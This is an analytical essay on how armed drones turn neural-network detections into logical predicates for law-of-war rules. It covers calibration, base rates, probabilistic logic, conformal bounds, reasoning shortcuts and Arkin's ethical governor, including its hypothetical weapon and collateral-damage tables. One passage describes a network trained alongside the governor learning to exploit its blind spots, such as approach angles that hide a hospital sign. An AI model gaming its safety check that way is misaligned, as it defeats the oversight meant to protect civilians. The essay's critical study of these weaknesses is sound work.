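A camera frame is a grid of perhaps two million pixels. A neural network called a detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each label it has learned a score, such as 0.91 for "military truck". Other software tracks each box from frame to frame and uses the drone's position and the camera's angle to place the object on a map.

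The software then has to turn these numbers into statements, and the simplest way is to use a threshold. If the designer sets it at 0.90, a score of 0.91 makes military_vehicle(truck3) true. The truck's map position makes inside_zone(truck3) true. If the rule requires only those two predicates, it permits a strike on the third truck.

A rule can test only what the detector has found. If the detector misses two people carrying a stretcher behind the truck, no predicate represents them, and a rule that protects the wounded cannot take effect. The detector also has a fixed list of labels. If "ambulance" is not on the list, the detector will label an ambulance as a truck or a bus, possibly with a high score.

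### What a score means

A score of 0.91 looks like a probability, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it is one. A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

P(label is correct | score = s) = s

To check whether a network's scores are calibrated, engineers run it on labelled images that it did not see in training, group the results by score and count the correct ones. Suppose 1,000 vehicles score about 0.95. If the network is calibrated, it identifies about 950 of them correctly. If it identifies only 800 correctly, it is overconfident, and a rule that accepts these results accepts four times as many errors as the designer expected. Engineers can often correct this by rescaling the scores, so that the old 0.95 becomes 0.80. The correction is valid only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test images.

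A fixed threshold discards information even when the scores are calibrated. Scores of 0.91 and 0.999 both become "true", and the rule component doesn't receive the other candidate labels. It therefore can't distinguish a case where the remaining 0.09 belonged to "bus" from one where it belonged to "ambulance", a difference that matters a great deal to a commander. The threshold also hides how uncertainty grows across several objects. If ten trucks in a convoy each score 0.95, the rule component receives ten true predicates, but the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the errors are independent.

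### When half the identified targets are civilian

The share of vehicles in an area that are military, known as the base rate, affects these results as much as the quality of the network. Consider a classifier with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of military vehicles, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of civilian vehicles unflagged. It watches an area where 1 vehicle in 20 is military. Out of 2,000 vehicles, it produces these results:

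| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| All vehicles | 190 | 1,810 | 2,000 |

Half of the flagged vehicles are civilian. Yet "target identified" is true for all 190, and the rule component handles the 95 civilian vehicles exactly as it handles the 95 military ones. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

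P(military | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

In an area where half the vehicles are military, the same classifier would be right about 95% of the vehicles it flags. A network calibrated on a balanced set of test images can therefore be badly overconfident over a market town, where few vehicles are military. Engineers can correct the scores if they know what share of the local vehicles are military, but that share differs between a front-line track and a main road, and between noon and curfew.

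For 95% of its flags in the original area to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 5 of the 1,900 civilian vehicles, or 1 in 380, instead of 1 in 20. Checking the next frame helps less than a second, independent observation, which would raise the probability that a flag is correct from 50% to 95%. The next frame shows the network the same vehicle from almost the same angle, so the network will usually repeat its mistake. The commander may improve accuracy more by choosing a zone that few civilian vehicles enter.

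### How much doubt the law tolerates

Articles 50(1) and 52(3) of Additional Protocol I require a presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, but neither defines how much doubt is enough. Article 52(3) covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as the taxi near the convoy. An unmarked truck may fall outside it, but the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target still applies.

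The 2015 US manual on the law of war denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also allows attacks despite some doubt, if the attackers decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt, a law professor who had argued for a presumption since 2016, welcomed the change. He rejects the stricter view that any doubt rules out an attack, which he considers unrealistic and contrary to the drafting history of Article 50. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, also writing in Articles of War, regard "presumption" as a misnomer.

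Armed forces have used several phrases for the certainty they require. Schmitt lists "reasonable certainty" from an American rules-of-engagement card for Iraq, "substantial doubt" from the British manual and "near certainty" from American counterterrorism strikes. None is defined as a percentage. He argues that no single threshold could be right, because the legal test is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. In his view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target would be more valuable, and less when a mistake would kill more civilians.

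A flag that is wrong half the time would fail any of these standards if the attacker had no other information. In 2016, Schmitt and two co-authors wrote that the presumption should apply at least where an officer "is not fairly confident" that the target is lawful, and nobody can be fairly confident at even odds. The rule component would still record the target as identified. One remedy is to give the predicate three values, "established", "refuted" and "in doubt", and to make the rule treat "in doubt" as civilian. Someone must still decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt, which is a legal decision even if an engineer enters it as a number in a settings file.

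Schmitt's flexible standard is harder to program than a fixed one. If the software lowers its threshold for valuable targets and the detector mistakes a milk tanker for a missile launcher, the false label makes the target seem more valuable and so lowers the certainty required to act on that label. Schmitt partly anticipates this by saying that attackers should discount a target's value by their uncertainty about its identity. A high fixed threshold seems safer for a machine. It will cause some false vetoes, but a commander may lawfully impose it as a rule of engagement.

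### Keeping the probabilities

Designers can use the network's scores directly in the rules' calculations instead of cutting each score off at a threshold, an approach called probabilistic logic programming. ProbLog, introduced in 2007, extends Prolog by attaching probabilities to facts. DeepProbLog (2018) lets a neural network supply those probabilities, and Scallop, a later language, does much the same with faster approximate methods.

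Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the calculation that systems like DeepProbLog perform. The program considers every combination of true and false predicates, which logicians call a possible world. It adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the conclusion holds:

P(conclusion | image) = sum of P(world | image) over all worlds where the rules give the conclusion

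Suppose a rule classifies a vehicle as military if it carries a mounted gun or army markings. A truck is half hidden by smoke, and the network gives each of these two predicates a probability of 0.8. The program needs the probability of each world, meaning each combination of true and false predicates, but the network gives only the two separate probabilities. The usual shortcut is to assume that the predicates are independent and multiply.

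| Gun | Markings | Military by the rule? | Probability if independent | Probability if the errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.16 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the two scores are independent, the probability that the vehicle is military is 0.96, which passes a threshold of 0.95. But the smoke may be making both scores uncertain. In one such scene out of five, the vehicle might be a civilian crane truck whose boom looks like a gun and whose company logo looks like an army marking. The correct probability is then 0.80, and the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle is 20% instead of 4%. Checking the two scores separately would not have revealed the error, because each was perfectly calibrated.

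van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, note that DeepProbLog and Scallop both treat their basic probabilistic facts as independent. A programmer can get round this by adding a fact for the common cause, here the smoke, and making both predicates depend on it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, accordingly describe independence as a modelling choice and not a limit of the languages. But the programmer has to think of the smoke in advance and estimate its effect.

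Programmers accept independence largely because the full calculation takes so much computation. Just 20 yes-or-no predicates give more than a million possible worlds. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact structure that avoids listing every world, though in the worst case this structure also grows exponentially. Scallop can keep only the most probable proofs of a conclusion, which tends to make the conclusion look less probable than it is. That error is cautious if the conclusion is "this vehicle is military", but dangerous if it is "this strike would endanger a hospital".

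### Error bounds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. It does not require the network's scores to be calibrated. Engineers measure the network's errors on a set of N examples with known answers, sort them from smallest to largest, and choose an acceptable failure rate α. The bound q is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Then

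P(error on a new example ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest error. For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the score of the correct label. If q is 0.7, the software keeps every label that scores at least 0.3 on a new image. The result is a set of labels, such as {military truck} or {military truck, ambulance}. Sets produced this way contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. A cautious rule would permit a strike only if every label in the set described a lawful target.

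This guarantee, called coverage, is an average over all the vehicles the camera sees. The classifier in the base-rate example gives one label per vehicle and is right for 1,900 of the 2,000, so it achieves 95% coverage even though half of the vehicles it flags as military are civilian. Calculating coverage separately for military and civilian vehicles would not reveal this, because the classifier is right about 95% of each. Coverage can also be high even when the sets fail on rare objects. If ambulances make up 1% of traffic, the sets could omit the right label for every ambulance and still cover 99% of vehicles.

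The method also requires the new examples to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. In practice, both must come from the same conditions. Snow, a new model of truck or a different camera can break this assumption, and an enemy who uses disguises or decoys breaks it deliberately. The software will still label its results "95%", because it has no correct answers to check them against during the mission.

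In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied the method to errors in estimating position. They observed that a network's errors depend on what the vehicle is doing. Motion blur, for instance, gets worse with speed. A single bound for every situation has to be wide enough for the worst one, so they divided situations into regions and calculated a bound for each. They allowed each of the M regions a failure rate of α/M to keep the total at α. With seven regions and a total rate of 5%, that is about 0.7% each.

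They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a small car must climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from a grey-scale image, while the simulator supplied the exact speed. They ran 4,000 simulated journeys with blurred images, using half to set the bounds and half to test them. They then calculated the range of states the car could reach over 90 steps, with 95% confidence. With seven regions, the largest range was 0.115 in the simulator's units, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds varied only with time. The calculation took about five times as long as the earlier method's.

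The network's training data did not include this blur, but the bounds could account for it because they were set using journeys with the same blur. Every journey also used the same controller, and Waite and colleagues leave the case of data from a different controller to future work. This matters for a hybrid architecture because a rule component that steers the drone away from hospitals changes the angles from which the camera views them. Engineers would have to collect the examples with the rules already running.

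Such bounds are useful for predicates about distance. Suppose the drone estimates that a truck is 520 metres from the hospital, with an error of up to 40 metres. The predicate "at least 500 metres away" is not established, so the strike should wait. But a bound on position doesn't show whether the truck is an ambulance.

### A civilian drone that works this way

*NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds most of this chain for a peaceful task, choosing where a drone can safely land. A small network assigns each part of the camera image to a category such as grass, water, person or paved area. Ordinary geometric software groups these parts into regions and works out how the regions relate. This produces a scene graph, with regions as nodes and relations such as near_to(x,y) as links. The graph includes a probability for each fact and is the rules' only source of information about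 the image.

The rules are a fixed Scallop program that computes hazard(x) and safe(x) for each possible landing site. OpenAI's o3 model drafted them before the tests, and experts corrected the drafts after seeing how they performed on sample scenes. No language model runs on the drone. A site must also remain free of hazards over several consecutive frames, which filters out brief errors such as a momentary "water" label at the edge of a pavement. The drone's task affects only the ranking of sites that have passed. In an emergency landing, a nearer site can rank higher, but any site the rules classify as hazardous is still excluded.

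The researchers tested the system in 72 simulated scenes where people had already marked the safe areas. The table shows how often each method's landing point fell inside a marked area.

| Method | Safe landing points in 72 scenes |
|---|---|
| NEUROSYMLAND | 61 |
| The same scene graph with non-probabilistic rules | 58 |
| PEACE | 57 |
| SegOpticalFlow | 53 |
| SafeUAV | 47 |
| A vision-language model choosing directly | 37 |

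The scene graph and explicit rules account for most of this result, and keeping the probabilities added only three scenes. NEUROSYMLAND also had smaller safety margins. In the worst fifth of its successful landings, it came within 28 pixels of an obstacle, compared with about 41 for the version with non-probabilistic rules and 42 for PEACE. The team did not fly a real drone.

Most of the remaining failures began in perception. In one scene the network labelled a paved area as gravel and the pipes lying beside it as paved area. The system then applied its rules correctly to false facts. Checking several frames could not catch the error, because the network made the same mistake in each. Qian and colleagues conclude that the quality of the facts limits the quality of the reasoning, and list calibrating the network's uncertainty as future work.

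They also ran 100 trials on a Jetson Orin Nano, a minicomputer from the same Nvidia family as those investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones. Processing each frame took just over a second, of which the rules took only 20 milliseconds. A cheap drone therefore has enough computing power to run a rule set of this size, but producing the facts is slow. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 metres while the system processes one frame.

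Rules can also catch some perception errors before they do harm. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking scene graphs for impossible arrangements, such as a pedestrian and a car occupying the same space. A check like this might have caught the pipes if someone had written a rule about the usual width of paved areas. It would not catch an ambulance labelled as a truck, because a truck could plausibly be there.

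### Right verdicts from wrong concepts

NEUROSYMLAND's designers trained its network separately, on images in which people had labelled each object. Labelling is expensive, so researchers often train the network and the rules together and give them only the correct final answer. The network then has to learn what each predicate means from those answers alone, and it can learn the wrong meaning while still producing the right answers. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut.

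Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Both lead to the same action, so a network that confuses them still stops whenever it should and receives no correction. More data does not help, even if it includes every combination of lights and pedestrians. The fault becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then drive at pedestrians.

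In a military example, suppose a drone's rules forbid strikes on ambulances and on school buses, and engineers train the system only on whether each strike was lawful. The network could learn to label ambulances as school buses and school buses as ambulances, and the system would still give the right verdict every time. If headquarters later added an exception for school buses carrying enemy soldiers, the drone might apply it to an ambulance. The trace would be misleading, because it would record the ambulance as a "school bus". A mathematical proof that the system never permits a strike on an ambulance would also be misleading, because "ambulance" in the proof means whatever the network has learned to label as one.

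van Krieken and colleagues showed how readily this happens in a small experiment. They gave a network pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and told it only whether the two were different. Swapping all the zeros and ones leaves every answer correct. All 20 training runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them learned the digits the wrong way round.

Ideally, the network's output would show that the digits could go either way round. A network that treats the two digits as independent cannot produce such an output. If it gives each digit an even chance of being 0 or 1, all four combinations become equally likely, and half of them contradict the answer it learned. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) had already proved that this assumption pushes networks towards confident answers in general. In the 2025 experiment, a network that scored whole combinations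 of digits and was trained with a suitable objective did learn to divide its probability evenly between the two possibilities.

Work from 2026 has made it easier to predict where shortcuts will occur. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, which are ways of swapping concepts that leave every rule satisfied. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 shortcuts, all in multiplications whose answer was zero, as the theory had predicted. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the network can misread the other digit without penalty. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead.

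These are toy problems, but legal prohibitions have the same structure. If a hospital lies within the blast radius, the strike is forbidden whatever else the scene contains. Such scenes would not help a network trained only on verdicts learn to tell taxis from military trucks. Many training scenes that show civilian life in detail would be of this kind.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes another type of shortcut, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially, without confusing two concepts. A network that never reports a hospital always satisfies "if there is a hospital, do not strike." A training penalty for rule violations, like the one weighted by λ, would reward this if nothing else in the training required the network to find hospitals.

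The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts directly, as Qian and colleagues did. For a weapon, the cost of labelling is hard to accept as a reason to skip it, at least for the predicates that protect people. Engineers can also train several networks separately and compare their labels, since networks that have learned different shortcuts will produce different labels even when they reach the same verdict.

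### Status that depends on conduct

The discussion so far has assumed that the image shows enough to determine the right label. This is often true of a tank, or of a red cross painted on a roof. Even a correct label may not settle the legal question, because the tank's crew may be surrendering, or the enemy may be firing mortars from the building marked with the red cross. But engineers can at least measure how often the network recognises tanks and red crosses by testing it on thousands of pictures of them.

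They can't do the same for civilians who lose protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt gives the example of a person near a road with digging tools, who may be going to bury a bomb or may be a farmer on the way to work. The two can look identical in every frame. They differ in what they intend and have done before, so an accurate network could output only "person with a shovel". States also disagree about the law. Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* describes diverging practice on both the presumption and when a civilian is taking a direct part. Two people labelling the same training video could therefore follow their own governments' guidance correctly and still give different answers.

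Surrender is easier to see, but the gesture is brief and ambiguous. A driver who climbs out of a truck in the convoy and raises both arms may be surrendering or signalling to the truck behind. Article 41 protects anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. If the detector missed the gesture and the surrender predicate stayed false, the attack could therefore still be unlawful.

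The word "identify" causes part of the difficulty because it covers several tasks. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found at least five meanings in the Geneva negotiations. They range from detecting that something is there, through matching it to a stored profile, to classifying it legally as a military objective. A detector does the first two of these. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, also treats legal qualification as a separate stage from classifying and locating a target. For a predicate, profile_matched would be a more accurate name than target_identified, which a programmer may use to mean that the profile matched but a lawyer may read as a legal finding.

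Sari also argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object that the weapon attacks. If a commander orders the drone to find military trucks, nobody can finish verifying the targets before launch, because nobody yet knows which trucks the drone will attack. The duty therefore continues after activation, when only the drone may be close enough to see the target. The ICRC, by contrast, expects the commander to complete the legal assessment beforehand.

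Automatic guns that defend ships avoid much of the difficulty of turning detections into legal facts, because most of what they detect in the areas where they fire is a real threat, and an incoming missile cannot surrender. A drone above a convoy has neither advantage. Its detector may identify every truck correctly and still give the rules no predicate for a driver's raised arms or for patients on the ground floor of an apartment building.

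## The veto before firing

Once software has turned the camera's output into predicates, a rule component can test each proposed strike before the weapon fires. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan set out the first detailed design for such a component in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). They built a prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army Research Office funding and ran it in simulation. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

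### Between the controller and the weapon

Arkin and colleagues borrowed the word "governor" from the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within limits. A robot's controller decides what to do next and sends commands to the actuators, the motors and release mechanisms that carry them out. The ethical governor sits between the two and examines every lethal command. With ρ for the proposed action and ∅ for "no lethal action", it computes

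G(ρ) = ρ if ρ passes every test, otherwise ∅

In the simulation, ∅ meant that the drone continued its mission without firing. The governor also reports which rule failed to the operator and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another plan.

The governor needs only the proposed action from the controller, so engineers could attach it to many kinds of controller. The researchers call it a "bolt-on" component and a deliberate bottleneck. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) objects that such a bottleneck only restrains actions that something else has proposed, and that it cannot learn. The first objection is partly fair, since the governor can change the weapon and the aim but cannot initiate a warning to a hospital. The inability to learn is an advantage, because lawyers who had approved the rules would have to start their review again if the machine rewrote them during a mission.

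### Constraints and evidence

The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. The published example protects cultural property:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A sentence forbidding attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings |
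| Classification | Left out of the example; the options include discrimination and proportionality |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" here means identified as an enemy with enough certainty. The prohibition applies if the logical form is true. The descriptions are for people, and the software never compares them with the logical form, so only a human reviewer can notice that the two differ.

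Prohibitions from the law of armed conflict go into long-term memory, because they stay the same from mission to mission. Changing them requires "two-key" permission, so one person can't do it alone. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory and can be prohibitions or obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The "active" field lets staff switch a rule on or off for a mission and records operator overrides.

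When the controller proposes a lethal action, an evidence generator gathers the proposal, the sensor data, the mission map and any outside intelligence. It converts them into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" and posts these on the evidence blackboard, a shared memory. The constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints. The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, then checks them against the statements on the blackboard. Its result goes to the lethality permitter, which every lethal command must pass through to reach the actuators. The governor rebuilds all the evidence for each proposal.

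The design relies on the perception software to assign each object a class, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. Commanders set the required certainty before the mission. If the certainty for a target is too low, the robot could move to get a better view instead of firing.

### The order of the tests

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. A separate component handles that acceptance, the responsibility advisor that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed. The governor then works through four tests:

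1. The target must be identified with enough certainty.
2. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one vetoes the strike.
3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. A search must find a weapon and a release position that cause a tolerable amount of harm.

The governor lets an action through only if it is both not forbidden and obligatory, written ¬F(a) ∧ O(a) in deontic logic, so it blocks any strike that is permitted but not required. This obligation test is unusual, and it is stricter than the law of armed conflict, which limits attacks without ordering anyone to make them. In a chapter for a collection from UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin describes the obligation as coming from a human commander. Every strike is therefore linked to somebody's order, but that order may not name a specific target. For example, the order "enemy convoys must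 be engaged", entered before launch, covers convoys that nobody has yet seen.

When people surrender or are wounded, the algorithm has the robot call friendly forces to take them prisoner, but only after a prohibition has blocked the strike. A driver with raised arms is therefore safe only if the perception software has recognised the gesture and somebody has stored a prohibition on attacking people who surrender.

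Don Howard's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* (2023) defends Arkin's approach on the ground that a robot built this way defaults to "no fire" whenever it is uncertain. That is true of the target's identity and of the obligation, because missing evidence makes either test fail. But when evidence for a prohibition is missing, the prohibition does not block the strike. If a shrine is missing from the map and the camera does not recognise it, nothing on the blackboard places the target near a landmark, so the cultural-property formula is false and the strike passes. A hospital rule that relies on default negation has the same weakness.

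In the main listing of the 2009 report, the instruction to optimise proportionality leads straight to "Engage Target", with no branch for a search that fails. The accompanying text and a second listing make clear that failure should block the strike. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner published a corrected listing with the missing branch in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012). A programmer who worked only from the original main listing could have built a robot that fired after finding no acceptable way to do so.

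### Choosing a weapon and a release position

A module called the collateral damage estimator carries out the final test. It relies on data about each weapon, and the researchers gave these hypothetical figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
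| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and considers the release positions from which it would neutralise the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, then keeps the position with the lowest total. It looks up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance, which the researchers call its military necessity:

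| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is too great, the estimator tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapons are left, it vetoes the strike. Arkin and colleagues also describe the values in this table as purely hypothetical.

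The search is based on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely to avoid intending them. The algorithm falls short of the principle because it stops at the first weapon whose harm is tolerable. It finds the least harmful place to drop the bomb, but if the harm there is acceptable, it never checks whether a missile would do less.

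The hypothetical figures give each of the simulated drone's four Hellfires a 20% chance of success. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The bomb has a 90% chance of success but endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large as a single missile does. A commander might well prefer the missiles, so a strike with the bomb could pass all four tests and still breach the Article 57 duty on the choice of weapons.

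### A funeral and a convoy

The researchers demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator. A fixed-wing drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route, with authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The researchers rated the targets' military necessity as relatively low, at level 2. They also set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

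In the first demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The evidence generator posts that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is within the kill zone and is close to a cultural landmark. The last statement triggers the cultural-property prohibition. The interpreter signals the lethality permitter to block the strike and sends the planning software the rule responsible. The governor stops there, without checking the obligations or running the search.

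Arkin and colleagues modelled this scene loosely on a real event. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* describes a very similar one from July 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan considered bombing a large gathering of Taliban but decided against it. NBC News had reported that officers wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no reason in its statement, but said observers had watched the group "over a significant period of time" before concluding that it was in a cemetery and probably holding a funeral. In the simulation, that conclusion was already on the map. Defence officials declined to promise that such sites would always be avoided, whereas the governor's rule has no exceptions.

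In the second demonstration, an enemy convoy is between a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks an attack on the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the estimator begins its search with the GBU-12. It rejects a release position whose blast would damage the hospital, because the law of war prohibitions forbid that. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify so much harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the strike, although it may kill the people in the taxi.

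People in the buildings may be less safe than this suggests. Under the example weapon data, the bomb must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to harm the soldiers in it, and it can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. Anyone who lives within 1,000 feet of the convoy is therefore inside the danger radius of any bomb that lands close enough to harm the soldiers. Arkin and colleagues mention only the taxi's occupants as people who might die, so their simulation apparently counts people inside an undamaged building as safe.

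In both demonstrations, the target had been correctly identified before the governor started, so the drone did not have to tell soldiers from mourners or military trucks from delivery vans. The runs show that the logic executes in the right order and that a veto stops the simulated weapon, but they are not evidence that such a system can tell who may be attacked. The researchers call accurate identification "a major assumption" of their work.

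### The encoded rules compared with the law

The cemetery veto was probably a false veto. The law protects cultural property from direct attack and from excessive incidental harm, but enemy soldiers do not become immune by standing near it. The constraint's full description follows the law by referring to attacks on the property. Its logical form instead uses "within proximity", which is much broader and appears nowhere in the description.

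A commander may lawfully order a drone to keep away from cemeteries, and the 2006 case suggests that American commanders did so. But the constraint's origin field says "Laws of war", so an officer reading the trace would see the law given as the reason for blocking a strike that only a policy ruled out. Anyone who later wanted to relax the policy would need the two-key permission, because the constraint is stored in long-term memory. Filing the constraint as a rule of engagement would solve both problems without changing which strikes the governor blocks.

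The prototype's hospital rule is also stricter than the law because it copies the treaty phrase "in no circumstances" but leaves out the exception for hospitals that are misused.

The necessity table can permit attacks that the law forbids. The governor looks up a priority number and one of four grades of harm instead of weighing the expected civilian harm against the advantage of the particular attack. Trucks taking ammunition to tonight's battle and empty trucks driving home may share a priority number because both are convoys, though destroying them offers very different advantages. For targets at level 5, the top priority, the table permits even "high" harm, so the lookup can never veto a strike on them, however many civilians it would kill, even though the law recognises no target that justifies unlimited civilian deaths.

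The verdict can depend on who assigns the necessity levels. The 2009 report first rates the targets' necessity as relatively low, then as moderate when discussing the convoy. Moving from level 2 to level 3 would raise the tolerated harm from low to medium. An officer who raised a target's level by one could therefore change the verdict without changing any rule, and the trace would show a normal lookup.

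### With a neural network as the controller

The simulated controller followed a fixed instruction to attack every identified enemy. Engineers could replace it with a trained network without redesigning the governor, as long as the network outputs proposed actions such as "attack truck 3 with a missile". Many networks that fly drones output steering commands instead. If the drone is the bomb, like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia, there is no separate command to fire. The governor would have to detect when a turn becomes an attack, and it is unclear what "no lethal action" would mean for a drone that is already diving.

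The governor's check is also less useful if the evidence generator takes its labels from the network that proposed the strike, because the governor then repeats that network's labeling mistakes. It can still catch errors that show up in other data, such as a target outside the kill zone. To catch a wrong label, the governor needs evidence from a separate source, such as a different sensor or a person.

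Repeated proposals add another risk because the governor checks each one afresh. A network that gets no reward for holding fire may propose the same strike frame after frame. If each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly permitting the strike, the chance of at least one false permission in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real figure would tend to be lower because errors in successive frames are usually similar, but one false permission is enough to allow the strike. Designers could make a veto last until new evidence arrives or a person lifts it.

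The network may also learn to exploit the governor's blind spots if engineers train it with the governor switched on. Training rewards strikes that go through, so it would reward approaching from an angle at which the camera misses the hospital sign, even though nobody intended this. Training the network separately from the governor avoids this problem but results in more vetoes.

The alternative to a governor is to train the network on examples of lawful conduct. Schieman (2022) explains in *LAWS and the Law* that the network would then learn, at best, a close approximation of the rule that attacking civilians is always forbidden. A governor keeps the prohibition absolute, whatever the network proposes, but only for civilians whom the perception software recognises as civilians.

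Arkin and colleagues later added a partial safeguard for when the governor's forecasts prove wrong. After each strike, the "ethical adaptor" compares the observed civilian casualties and damage with the estimate. Unexpected harm increases a number called guilt. The researchers stress that this is only a variable and that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The number cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes.

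In one simulated example, a drone drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm, and the blast kills two non-combatants and badly damages a building. The drone can see the damage to the building, but ground troops have to report the deaths. A neural network error could also make the adaptor fail. If the software has labelled an ambulance as a military truck, it may count the dead medics as enemy soldiers and add nothing for their deaths.

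### Whether robots could obey the law better than soldiers

Arkin built the governor because human soldiers often break the law. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he predicts that robots will never be perfect but could do better than people. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It has no fear or anger, may carry better sensors, and can combine more information in the time available. It could also report abuses by the soldiers beside it. Arkin adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to dismiss information that contradicts what they expect. He cites this tendency as a probable factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

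His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If a comrade had injured or killed an innocent person, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report it.

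These figures are strong evidence that anger and group loyalty lead to abuse. They are weaker evidence for armed robots, because the survey measured attitudes and reported mistreatment, not how often soldiers attacked the wrong target. Nobody has a comparable figure for machines. Some of the benefits also don't require autonomy, since the pilot of a remotely controlled drone doesn't need to fire in self-defence either. Arkin acknowledges that remote crews have still made serious errors.

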